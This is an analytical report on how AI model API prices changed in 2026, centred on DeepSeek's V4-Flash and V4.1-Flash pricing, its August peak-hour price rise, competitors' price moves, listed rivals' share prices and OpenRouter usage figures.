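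Two other American companies were competing on price before V4-Flash-0731 appeared. In July SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, its most capable model at the time, at the price OpenAI had originally charged for Luna. Meta, which had published its models' weights for years, released Muse Spark 1.1 as a low-priced closed model. The next version, Muse Spark 1.2, matched Opus 4.8's score of 57 at $0.40 per task, about a fifth of Opus 4.8's cost.

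### Services that subsidised V4-Flash

Some companies outside China responded to V4-Flash by selling it below DeepSeek's price or giving it away. Nous Portal's 90% discount would have cut the price of the standard session to about 2 cents. If Nous bought its tokens from DeepSeek, it lost about 17 cents on each such session. The coding agent Cline began giving V4-Flash away on 1 August.

Software companies could treat such offers as advertising because V4-Flash tokens were cheap. QbitAI reported that OpenCode, another coding agent, counted 8 trillion V4-Flash tokens on its platform on 1 August alone. With the standard session's mix of tokens, that day's use would cost about $150,000 at DeepSeek's list prices and almost $10 million on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same offer with a leading American model would be ruinous. Heavy use during a giveaway is weak evidence, though, of how many people would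 stay once they had to pay.

### Share prices of listed rivals

Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong on 3 August, the first trading day after V4-Flash's release. Reuters linked the rise to Qwen3.8-Max. Shares in Z.ai fell by more than 10% at one point that morning. It is unclear whether the release caused Z.ai's fall, because shares in Z.ai and MiniMax had been falling for weeks and continued to swing sharply through August.

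| Date | Z.ai | MiniMax | News at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | −28.5% | −15.6% | News about their rival Moonshot |
| 3 August | −8.1% | no figure | Alibaba's launch, first trading day after V4-Flash |
| 6 August | +5.1% | +20.3% | Mainland investors gained access to MiniMax shares |
| 14 August | almost −6% | over −10% | GLM-5.3, one day after DeepSeek announced higher prices |
| 18 August | −16.6% | −12.2% | Investors waiting for half-year results |
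| 24 August | over −10% | almost −11% | No cause reported |

Except for 17 July, these figures come from reports published during the trading day, so the closing prices may differ. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) recorded the largest fall, two weeks before V4-Flash-0731 was released. 香港商報's *智譜港股早盤跌超10% 市值較歷史高點蒸發逾七成* (2026) attributed the 3 August fall to lower valuations of AI companies worldwide, the end in early July of a ban on share sales by some early investors, and new models from Moonshot and ByteDance, without naming DeepSeek.

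Later share price movements also fit poorly with V4-Flash as the main cause. Z.ai traded at HK$908 on the morning of 3 August but must have closed at about HK$1,200 or more on 17 August, because it was still at about HK$1,000 or higher after falling 16.6% the next day. MiniMax fell to HK$293 on 18 August but was still 36% above its 17 July price. If investors had mainly feared DeepSeek's low prices, the price rise it announced on 13 August should have helped both companies, but 每日经济新闻's *港股AI应用板块午后跌幅扩大，MINIMAX-W跌超10%* (2026) reported that both fell the following day. DeepSeek released its stronger V4-Pro at about the same time, which may have offset any relief.

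Yicai gave price competition as one of several reasons for the fall on 18 August. When Z.ai and MiniMax listed in January, investors had few other ways to buy shares in a Chinese developer of large models, and paid a premium for them. By August new models were appearing almost every week, and Moonshot was preparing to list. Investors had also hoped for a larger flagship from Z.ai than GLM-5.3. 东方财富网's *港股AI大模型双雄重挫逾13% 卖空数据创阶段新高* (2026) reported that short selling of both shares had reached a recent high just before the fall.

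### The "death zone"

*DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) described the idea of a DeepSeek "death zone", in which more expensive or less capable models would no longer have a market. The report also noted questions about the planned stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose profits DeepSeek might threaten.

The argument is strongest for models that cost more than V4-Flash and are no more capable. At the start of August, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek's own V4-Pro preview all fit this description. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the same index score as V4-Flash but cost $0.50 per task instead of $0.03, while Qwen3.7-Max scored lower and cost $0.54. A customer who wanted only what the index measures had no reason to choose any of the three. But V4-Flash can't read images, so it could not replace Gemini 3.6 Flash for tasks that required this.

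QbitAI extended the argument to better models. If V4-Flash is only a few points behind a model that costs many times more, buyers may decide that the difference isn't worth paying for. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive quoted by Axios, similarly said that the next, better model eventually stops mattering to the customer. Software that sends each request to the cheapest adequate model would speed up this shift, since expensive models would then receive only the hardest work.

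Friar argued for OpenAI that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, errors and human supervision, so a stronger model can be cheaper overall. OpenAI benefits from this view, but the calculation for Qwen3.8-Max supports it where failures are expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered a different defence, that greater use could make up for thinner margins.

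The companies' pricing suggests that they expected buyers to stay with the strongest models. OpenAI left Sol's price unchanged on the day it cut Luna's by 80%, and began selling a faster version of Sol at twice the price. Anthropic and Moonshot did not visibly lower their prices. These decisions are weaker evidence of what buyers did, but Z.ai's revenue provides some. 香港商報 reported that the annualised recurring revenue of Z.ai's model platform had grown 60-fold in twelve months, during which Z.ai raised its prices several times. However, the growth started from a small base, and most of it came before V4-Flash-0731.

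A death zone also lasts only as long as the cheaper supplier can serve everyone at its low price. DeepSeek announced its price increase less than two weeks after releasing V4-Flash, saying it needed to allocate resources more reasonably. At the new peak rates, which applied during Beijing working hours, the standard session cost $0.70 on V4-Flash and $0.50 on GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna had also scored one point higher on the index, so V4-Flash was in Luna's death zone during those hours.

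## The price rise of August and the cuts that followed

DeepSeek sold V4-Flash-0731 at the old prices for only seventeen days. On 6 August it told API customers that prices would soon go up, with "a relatively large increase expected", according to China Daily's *DeepSeek to increase prices for AI services* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026) pointed out that the notice gave neither the new rates nor a date. But the notice referred to overall pricing, which suggested a broader increase than the June plan to double prices for seven hours a day.

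China Daily also reported, incorrectly, that peak prices already applied on weekdays. A day earlier, Zieminski had found DeepSeek still announcing them as coming "soon", and Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) describes the prices before the rise as flat.

### The new price list

DeepSeek published the new prices on Thursday 13 August, together with the official version of V4-Pro. The prices took effect at 16:00 UTC on 16 August, which was midnight on 17 August in Beijing, so reports that give either date refer to the same moment. The first peak period began nine hours later, on Monday morning in Beijing. The table shows the prices in yuan per million tokens, from the China Securities Journal's *DeepSeek API服务，8月17日起调价* (2026).

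| Model and kind of token | Before | Off-peak | Peak | Rise at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, cached input | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 400% |
| V4-Flash, uncached input | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 200% |
| V4-Flash, output | 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 350% |
| V4-Pro, cached input | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1,100% |
| V4-Pro, uncached input | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 200% |
| V4-Pro, output | 6 | 13.5 | 27 | 350% |

In dollars, the price of V4-Flash's output rose from $0.28 to $0.66 off-peak and $1.32 at peak. The peak price was 4.7 times the old price in dollars but 4.5 times in yuan, because DeepSeek converted the new prices at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar and the old ones at about 7.1.

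Many reports led with a much larger number, including Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026). Only the price of V4-Pro's cached input at peak times rose that much, from 0.025 to 0.30 yuan. For V4-Flash, Caixin's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro正式版上线 调用价格大幅上涨* (2026) gave a maximum increase of 400%, also for cached input at peak times.

No real bill rose by 1,100%, since every job also uses output and some uncached input. The standard session on V4-Pro went from $0.55 to $2.11 at peak, an increase of about 280%, and to $1.06 off-peak. The price before the rise was also exceptionally low. When V4-Pro launched in April, its cached input cost 1 yuan, more than three times the new peak price, and the standard session cost $3.39. On V4-Flash, however, the standard session cost more at the new peak rates ($0.70) than at launch ($0.42).

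The price of cached input on V4-Pro rose so steeply mainly because DeepSeek simplified its price list, setting every V4-Pro price in yuan at exactly three times the V4-Flash price. Cached input had previously cost only 1.25 times as much on V4-Pro as on V4-Flash, which roughly matched the difference in the size of the two models' caches. No change in the models' design had made V4-Pro's cache three times as expensive to store as V4-Flash's, so the new price reflected costs less closely than the old one.

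V4-Pro customers got a better model for their money. In DeepSeek's own tests, the official version, V4-Pro-0813, scored 62.7 on DeepSWE, up from 12.8 for the preview, and 87.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 72.1. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on both. Artificial Analysis gave it 53 on the Intelligence Index, level with GLM-5.2 and behind at least eight other models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. V4-Flash customers would pay more for the same model they had been using since 31 July. On 21 August DeepSeek added an experimental version of V4-Flash that could read images, at V4-Flash's new prices.

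### Weekends off

The notice of 13 August kept the peak hours announced in June and made no exception for weekends. At some point between 21 August and 10 September, DeepSeek limited them to Monday through Friday, according to its *Models & Pricing* page. This reduced peak hours from 49 to 35 a week. A service with constant traffic would then pay an average of 21% more than the off-peak rate, instead of 29%.

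The effect of the August rise on a V4-Flash customer's costs therefore depended heavily on where its users were. With the weekend exemption, the standard session cost 35 cents during American office hours, 1.8 times as much as in July. With constant traffic all week, it averaged 42 cents. A Chinese company whose usage was spread evenly from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays paid an average of 62 cents per session, more than three times the July price.

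### Why DeepSeek raised its prices

DeepSeek's stated reason was "to allocate resources more reasonably". The company hoped that half-price tokens in the evening and at night would persuade customers to move some of their work to those hours. That explains the gap between peak and off-peak prices, but not why off-peak prices rose. DeepSeek had promised in June to leave off-peak prices alone, then raised V4-Flash's by 50% for uncached input, 125% for output and 150% for cached input. It could have created the gap without raising them. Apparently DeepSeek was also short of capacity for much of the night, or wanted more revenue, or both.

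There is good evidence that demand had surged. TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026) called V4-Flash-0731 the fastest-growing model ever by token usage and linked the planned increase to that growth. DeepSeek warned of the increase in the same week that V4-Flash topped OpenRouter's usage ranking. Experts cited by China Daily expected the official V4-Pro to further increase demand for computing, and each token on V4-Pro takes almost four times as much computation as one on V4-Flash. DeepSeek also capped simultaneous requests at 2,500 for V4-Flash and 500 for V4-Pro. The caps are consistent with a shortage, although any provider would probably set a lower limit for a model as large as V4-Pro.

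The supply of chips is harder to judge. American export controls bar Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's most advanced processors, Fortune noted in April, and DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei so that V4 would run on Huawei's Ascend chips instead. Digital Pakistan, drawing on Reuters, reported that in April DeepSeek expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply in the second half of 2026, once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 "supernodes" (large groups of linked chips) at scale.

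V4-Pro's price instead fell in the spring, before the supernodes were due, and rose in August. DeepSeek did not say in May whether Ascend deliveries explained that month's decision, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026), and it gave no delivery figures in August either. The shortage is well supported, but Huawei's part in it is a guess. Huawei may have delivered late, or demand may have outgrown deliveries that arrived on time.

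The third explanation is that DeepSeek was preparing for investors. Rai mentioned the price rise alongside the company's fundraising and planned share listing, and wrote that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, would for the first time have to balance investors' expectations against fast growth and the cost of infrastructure. The timing fits, but no report quotes an investor or a DeepSeek document that links the two. Fundraising had also been used to explain the permanent price cut in May, when Caixin noted that DeepSeek was looking for its first outside money. Because fundraising could explain both a cut and a rise, it is weak evidence for why DeepSeek made either change.

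The Korean brokerage KB Securities thought DeepSeek raised prices more to pay for large-scale infrastructure than to improve its profits, according to Asia Business Daily's *Are AI Stocks Really Overpriced?*. It expected prices to at most double, because other companies could download DeepSeek's models and sell tokens for less. For the standard session on V4-Pro, the off-peak price stayed just below that limit, at 1.9 times the old price, but the peak price was 3.8 times the old price.

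Of the three explanations, a shortage of chips explains the most. It accounts for the daytime surcharge, the higher prices at night and the timing of the rise, less than a week after DeepSeek released a far better model at the same price. DeepSeek's later conduct also suggests a shortage. In September it kept the peak surcharge even though its new model cost less to run. It also invited anyone with 2,000 AI chips and a storage cluster to get in touch about running that model, which a company with idle chips would have had less reason to do. In early November its service failed briefly twice within a week, and 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) listed a surge in use and tests of a new model as causes.

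### V4.1-Flash and the September cut

The higher prices for V4-Flash lasted less than four weeks. DeepSeek announced lower prices on 9 September and released a new model, V4.1-Flash, the next day. From noon Beijing time on 10 September, the off-peak prices for V4.1-Flash were $0.003 per million tokens of cached input, $0.15 for uncached input and $0.60 for output. Peak prices were twice as high.

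Reports give different sizes for the cut because they measure different prices. Yicai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (2026) put the fall in cached input at 60%, from 0.05 to 0.02 yuan. Bloomberg Intelligence put the cut at up to 32%, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. That figure matches the fall in uncached input, from $0.22 to $0.15, but does not cover cached input, which fell further. The output price fell by only about a tenth.

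These unequal cuts fit the new model's design fairly well. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, compared with 284 billion in V4-Flash, and its 40 layers are split evenly between an encoder and a decoder. It uses 8 billion active parameters to read a token of input and 16 billion to write a token, while V4-Flash used 13 billion for both. By that count, V4.1-Flash needs about 38% less computation per token to read new text and 23% more to write.

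| Kind of token | Change in V4.1-Flash's running costs | Change in yuan price |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | A quarter of the chip memory, an eighth of the disk space | −60% |
| Uncached input | 8 billion active parameters instead of 13 billion | −33% |
| Output | 16 billion active parameters instead of 13 billion | −11% |

The disk saving is twice the memory saving because V4.1-Flash doesn't store the most recent tokens' uncompressed entries on disk, where they took up nearly half of V4-Flash's cache. It recomputes them when it needs them, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). Output got slightly cheaper even though the model uses more parameters per token, probably because a smaller cache lets more customers share a chip. DeepSeek may also have accepted a lower margin.

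DeepSeek said in its release note that the new design served more users at a lower cost and that the company was "passing the savings on". The pattern of the cuts supports this claim much better than it would have supported a similar one in May, when V4-Pro's design had not changed. But savings cannot fully explain the September cut, which partly reversed an August increase that DeepSeek had made even though V4-Flash's running costs had not risen.

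In yuan, off-peak input prices returned to their July levels of 0.02 for cached input and 1 for uncached input, the rates TechNode (2026) took from DeepSeek's notice to customers. Output cost 4 yuan, twice the July price. The table reprices the standard agent session of 9 million cached input tokens, 1 million uncached input tokens and 100,000 output tokens.

| Model and period | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Standard session |
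|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, until 16 August | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.19 |
| V4-Flash, from 17 August, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | $0.35 |
| V4-Flash, from 17 August, peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | $0.70 |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.24 |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.47 |
| V4-Pro, until 16 August | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.55 |
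| V4-Pro, from 17 August, off-peak | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 | $1.06 |
| V4-Pro, from 17 August, peak | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 | $2.11 |

Off-peak, the session cost 23% more on V4.1-Flash than on V4-Flash in July, and at peak it cost almost two and a half times as much as in July. For a coding agent with 99% of its input cached, the off-peak increase would be larger, from about 7 cents to 10, because output makes up more of the bill.

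V4.1-Flash was also more capable. In DeepSeek's tests, it scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, up from 54.4 for V4-Flash-0731 and level with Claude Opus 5 at 74.0. It could read images, which V4-Flash could not. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, it scored 36.8 without tools, slightly below V4-Flash and far below Opus 5's 56.3. Artificial Analysis later found a similar pattern using version 4.3 of its index, which is harder than the version it used in early August. V4.1-Flash scored 40 and V4-Flash scored 35, with most of the gain in agent tasks and none on Humanity's Last Exam.

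### V4-Pro's cancelled retirement

DeepSeek withdrew V4-Flash from its API on 10 September and redirected requests for it to V4.1-Flash. It planned to do the same with V4-Pro four days later and charge those customers the Flash price. This would have cut their off-peak price for a standard session by more than three quarters, from $1.06 to $0.24.

Caixin's *DeepSeek发V4.1-Flash取代V4-Pro 价格下调* (2026) reported that some developers objected to DeepSeek replacing V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash, complaining that it should not make the decision for its users. A company that has tested its product on one model can't assume that another will behave the same way, even if the new model has better average scores. V4-Pro also remained stronger on some knowledge tests. It scored 42.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, about six points more than V4.1-Flash.

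Before the deadline, DeepSeek dropped its plan to retire V4-Pro and kept it available at the existing prices "in response to user demand". News reports from launch day, including The Next Web's, describe the retirement as settled, so readers who rely on them will wrongly conclude that V4-Pro's price fell in September. The episode suggests that some customers would rather pay over four times as much than switch models at a few days' notice.

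### Investors and rivals in September

Shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell more than 8% in Hong Kong on 10 September, and Alibaba's fell more than 2%, according to *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle. MiniMax's and Z.ai's shares had also fallen after DeepSeek's April cuts, and again in August, the day after DeepSeek announced that it would charge more. All three announcements came with or soon after a new DeepSeek model, so investors may have feared the stronger competitor more than its prices. Alibaba's smaller fall fits either explanation because it has a large business outside AI models.

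Tencent added V4.1-Flash to its agent products WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy on launch day and offered a discount for two weeks. Yicai quoted Tencent's AI team as saying that it had its own models but that open source beat proprietary. Tencent was DeepSeek's largest outside investor, so it had an interest in DeepSeek's success.

OpenAI made the most direct challenge on 22 September, when it began selling GPT-6 Luna, a successor to GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.10 for uncached input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.50 for output. The input price was half its predecessor's, and the output price was less than half. Yotta Labs called it "a new floor" for comparison. OpenAI must have been working on the model long before V4.1-Flash appeared, but it could have set the price at the last moment, and there is not enough public evidence to tell whether DeepSeek influenced that decision.

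At those prices the standard session costs $0.24 on GPT-6 Luna, the same as on V4.1-Flash off-peak and half as much as at peak. Off-peak, V4.1-Flash is cheaper for the standard session's mix of input and output if more than about 89% of the input is cached, and Luna is cheaper below that. Coding agents often exceed 89%, while jobs that read many new documents fall well short of it. At peak, Luna is cheaper at any level of caching. DeepSeek was clearly cheaper than OpenAI's cheapest model at the start of August, but by late September it was cheaper only for heavily cached work outside Beijing's office hours.

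By 10 September, OpenAI had also cut the price of its stronger GPT-5.6 Sol to $4 for input and $20 for output, from $5 and $30 at the end of July, according to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026). This lowered the cost of the standard session on Sol from $12.50 to $9.60. Anthropic and Moonshot still charged their August prices for Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

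Google extended its August discount on Gemini 3.7 Flash. In September it offered both that model and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output until 31 December. Meta's "Contributor" rate for Muse Spark 1.3 was even lower, at $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output, though its normal prices were $1.25 and $4.25.

Franzen lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at $1 for uncached input and $3 for output, with both prices doubled for long inputs. These figures conflict with Xiaomi's price cut in May, when it matched V4-Pro's much lower prices and stopped charging extra for long inputs. Either Xiaomi had reversed the cut by September or the comparison uses its old prices.

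Franzen ranked the models by the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens. By that measure, V4.1-Flash at peak ties with MiniMax-M3 at $1.50. The sum gives output as much weight as input and ignores cached input, so it is a poor guide to an agent's bill. Franzen also gives a more useful example, in which an agent rereads the same 500,000 tokens in 100 requests. The rereading would cost 15 cents on V4.1-Flash off-peak, but $25 on Claude Opus 5, $20 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $15 on Kimi K3.

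### Other companies that sell DeepSeek's models

Customers who disliked the August prices could still use V4-Flash through other companies, which could host it at their own prices because its weights were public. These companies pay for chips, electricity and staff but not for the model's research or training, so they can charge less than DeepSeek if their running costs are low enough.

Doubleword, a company that mainly runs large jobs without a tight deadline, did this in late August. Its price page for V4-Flash-0731 listed $0.09 for uncached input, $0.02 for cached input and $0.18 for output, compared with $0.22, $0.007 and $0.66 at DeepSeek off-peak. The standard session would cost at most $0.29 at Doubleword, 17% less than at DeepSeek off-peak and less than half DeepSeek's peak price. Doubleword charged still less to customers who could wait up to 24 hours, but that option doesn't suit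 an agent, which needs each answer before it can take the next step. Doubleword offered immediate service only in limited amounts.

DeepSeek kept its advantage on cached input even after raising the price. It stores text from earlier requests on cheap disks, and other hosts need similar software and storage to match its cache prices. Without them, a low listed price can still lead to a high bill. Yotta Labs sold V4-Flash at a flat $0.33 for input and $0.99 for output, halfway between DeepSeek's August off-peak and peak rates, and advertised the lack of separate cache prices as a convenience. The standard session would cost $3.40 there, almost ten times DeepSeek's off-peak price and nearly five times its peak price. For a single question with no earlier text to reuse, Yotta was cheaper than DeepSeek at peak.

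Customers often reach these hosts through OpenRouter, which passes each request to a company that runs the model. Its displayed price for V4-Flash-0731 changed 45 times in 91 days, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). The input price ranged from $0.0051 on 3 October to $0.44 on 20 October. On 4 December, the input price was $0.045 and the output price was $0.27.

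The headline attributes that day's cut to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek had stopped selling V4-Flash in September, so the price must have come from another host. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises R1 0528 prices, cuts V4.1 Flash prices* (2026) similarly describes an 83% fall on 15 November as DeepSeek's own. The price went from $0.30 and $1.20, the same as DeepSeek's peak rates, to about $0.05 and $0.20. Most likely OpenRouter showed a different host from one day to the next. These figures are useful evidence of what customers can find on the open market, but anyone who reads them as DeepSeek's list price will see dozens of cuts and increases that DeepSeek never made.

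Even if the $0.045 price is genuine, it may not make an agent cheaper to run. The standard session costs $0.24 on V4.1-Flash off-peak. At the $0.045 rate, it would cost about $0.15 if the host discounted cached input by 80%, but $0.48 with no discount. A customer whose requests move from one host to another can also lose the discount, because the new host has no stored copy of the earlier text.

V4.1-Flash is harder for small hosts to run than its predecessor. Its weights take up about 510 gigabytes, three times as much as V4-Flash's. Yotta Labs estimated that running it would take eight Nvidia H200 chips in practice, compared with two for V4-Flash. A host with enough customers can spread the cost of the chips across them, but a company that only wants to avoid DeepSeek's peak prices needs a much larger set-up than it did in August. DeepSeek promised in its launch announcement to help the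 open-source community adapt their software to the model and to look for ways to expand deployment.

### Prices in December 2026

DeepSeek's list prices for V4.1-Flash appear to be the same in December as on 10 September. The company's records show no change up to 13 November. On 26 November, overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) found the newest version on OpenRouter at DeepSeek's off-peak rates of $0.15 and $0.60. Other hosts had offered it for as little as $0.02 and $0.108 earlier that month.

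The newest version, V4.1-Flash-1017, replaced the September one on 17 October at the same price. According to vLLM, it has the same structure and differs only in its weights, so hosts could switch without changing their software. DeepSeek reported that its score rose from 74.2 to 77.0 on DeepSWE and from 36.8 to 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it drew level with V4-Pro. DeepSeek also reported that it gives shorter answers and completes tasks faster. Shorter answers lower the cost per task even at the same list price, since output makes up a quarter of the standard session's bill on V4.1-Flash, compared with about a seventh on V4-Flash in July.

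DeepSeek also began to charge for other services. It opened its web search engine to API customers in October, and in November it added tools for reading files and web pages, recognising speech and extracting text from images. A comparison of token prices may therefore leave out part of the cost of running an agent that uses these tools.

The table compares V4.1-Flash with the main alternatives. The DeepSeek and Google rates are for December, and the rest are list prices from September. For Gemini and MiniMax, the session cost assumes the usual 90% discount on cached input.

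| Model | Uncached input | Output | Standard session |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.47 |
| MiniMax-M3 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 | $1.06 |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | $1.80 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $4.18 |
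| Moonshot Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $7.20 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | $9.60 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $12.00 |

The most expensive model in the table costs 50 times as much as the cheapest. The cheap models near the top are close enough in price that customers can choose between them based on speed, caching and the time of day. Customers will pay for the expensive models near the bottom only if those models can do work that the cheap ones get wrong.

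DeepSeek's next move will probably be at the upper end of its range. In early November users noticed that the model offered as V4-Pro had improved, and took it for a test of V4.1-Pro. The developer of LobeHub, an agent program, ran it on 50 tasks, and it completed 32, compared with 24 for V4-Pro-0813. DeepSeek had promised in September that V4.1-Pro would follow V4.1-Flash, but gave no date or price.

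## Whether DeepSeek had lost market share and won it back

News reports of 3 August suggested that DeepSeek was trying to win back lost ground, but they gave no market-share figures. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026), called V4-Flash an attempt to "regain momentum". It said DeepSeek had dominated headlines about Chinese AI before being "besieged" by domestic rivals. Semafor concluded that DeepSeek was competing for market share, but based this partly on a 50% price cut that DeepSeek had not made.

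### Three markets before August

DeepSeek could have lost share among chatbot users in China, Chinese companies that pay for an API, or developers abroad. The release could do little to raise its share of chatbot users, because DeepSeek's app and website kept their existing models on 31 July and API prices don't matter to people who chat for free. Neither Reuters nor Semafor gave user numbers for the chatbot.

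Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek lost share among business users in China, but it predates V4 by more than half a year. Tech Edition's *DeepSeek faces growing competition from Alibaba and other Chinese AI rivals* (2025) cites data from PPIO, a Chinese cloud platform. DeepSeek had once accounted for nearly all use of open models on that platform, but by September 2025 it was losing share to Alibaba's Qwen and others. The data leave out closed models and DeepSeek's own API.

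The best figures are for developers who use OpenRouter, an American marketplace for models. The investor Tunguz found that DeepSeek led open models there early on, but that MiniMax and Kimi overtook it in late 2025 and early 2026. According to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share*, DeepSeek's models processed just under 10% of all tokens there at the start of 2026. Their share fell to 5% in February and March, when agents began to use far more tokens and DeepSeek had no model good enough for that work. After the V4 previews came out in April, DeepSeek's share rose to nearly 20% by early June.

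DeepSeek had therefore lost share among these developers and regained it about two months before the official release. In mid-June V4-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, with 4.63 trillion tokens a week, according to Digital Today.

DeepSeek lost first place in July, though its use kept growing. In the week of 13 to 19 July it came third with 5.35 trillion tokens, behind Tencent's Hy3 with 11.5 trillion and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with 9.19 trillion. Hy3 was free at the time, and 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) warned that use during a free period does not show that customers will stay. A week later Hy3 had fallen to 3.94 trillion tokens, according to 界面新闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*, probably because most of the free use had ended. MiMo-V2.5 then led with 10.5 trillion, and 叶 listed V4-Flash second and V4-Pro fifth.

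DeepSeek's two V4 models together had about 16.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in the last full week before the release, a share calculated from the following week's growth rates. All of DeepSeek's models had about 18% in June. At most, DeepSeek had lost a little market share to a free model and to a rival that had copied its prices.

### What OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter's weekly ranking adds up each model's input and output tokens, including reasoning tokens, as 第一财经's *DeepSeek调用量连续三周全球第一* (2026) explains. A cached input token counts as much as an output token, although DeepSeek charges 200 times as much for output. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that about 90% of the tokens processed by V4.1-Flash, V4-Flash's September successor, were cached.

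This method favours models that agents use. The agent that took 100 steps and built up a record of 200,000 tokens would add more than 10 million tokens to its model's total. OpenRouter found that an agent's request uses about 15 times as many tokens as a person's. The method also favours cheap models, because a customer who pays a few cents for a long session has little reason to shorten it.

DeepSeek's lead is smaller when measured by requests rather than tokens. In the week of 30 November to 6 December, its two leading models processed 42.2% of OpenRouter's tokens, but the company received 30.6% of the requests, according to 证券时报's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一*. OpenAI received 21.4% of requests and Google 17.6%. The average request to DeepSeek thus involved about 40,000 tokens, compared with 24,000 for all other companies. Four American developers received slightly more requests than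 four Chinese ones, 46.9% compared with 43.9%.

Comparisons between countries are also less reliable than they look, because headlines usually count only the nine or ten most used models. In the week of 3 to 9 August, the Chinese models in the top nine processed 3.7 times as many tokens as the American ones. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶，MiniMax等八款国产模型排名齐跌* counted the top 20 for the same week and found a ratio of only 2.4, because American use is spread over more models.

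OpenRouter is a small part of the market. Its figures exclude requests sent directly to a model developer's own API or through a cloud company, as well as the use of chat apps and of models that companies run themselves. OpenCode's 8 trillion V4-Flash tokens on 1 August were almost as many as OpenRouter processed in that whole week. TechNode reported that 5 trillion of OpenCode's tokens came from free trials and that developers paid for the other 3 trillion.

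OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. Its data are a good early measure of how price-sensitive developers react, but a bank in Shanghai with a yearly contract may behave differently.

### The August surge

After its release, TechCentral.ie called V4-Flash-0731 the fastest-growing model ever by token usage, but this was based on a claim by Ollama, a company that helps people run open models, about its own platform only. Ollama added capacity in the United States and Europe in response to the growth. OpenCode's growth was more modest, with usage and new subscriptions both rising by about 30% after the launch, according to Shen.

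The second claim was that use of V4-Flash-0731 on OpenRouter rose 570% in a week. 每日经济新闻 reported this figure for 3 to 9 August, when the model took first place with 8.83 trillion tokens. The percentage is so high partly because the model had been on sale for only about three days of the previous week. Some of its customers had also switched from the preview version, whose use fell 19%. Use of the two versions together rose 72%, from about 8.5 trillion to 14.7 trillion tokens. That is still remarkable growth, given that the model's price had not changed and OpenRouter as a whole grew by 21%.

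V4-Flash had also topped the ranking a week earlier, for 27 July to 2 August. The version in first place was the April preview, though some reports linked the result to the official release. 每日经济新闻 reported that use of the preview rose 13% that week, while use of MiMo-V2.5 fell 40%.

The table shows how many tokens V4-Flash and its successor processed on OpenRouter. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates how many tokens DeepSeek's own servers handled for OpenRouter's customers, and the last column gives weekly totals of those estimates. The totals cover all of DeepSeek's models, including V4-Pro, so they slightly overstate how much of the Flash models' traffic DeepSeek served itself.

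| Week | Versions counted | Tokens, all hosts | Share of OpenRouter | DeepSeek's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–26 July | V4-Flash preview | 6.4 trillion | 11% | 2.5 trillion |
| 27 July–2 August | Preview and 0731 | 8.5 trillion | 15% | 2.6 trillion |
| 3–9 August | Preview and 0731 | 14.7 trillion | 21% | 2.9 trillion |
| 10–16 August | | no figure | | 3.7 trillion |
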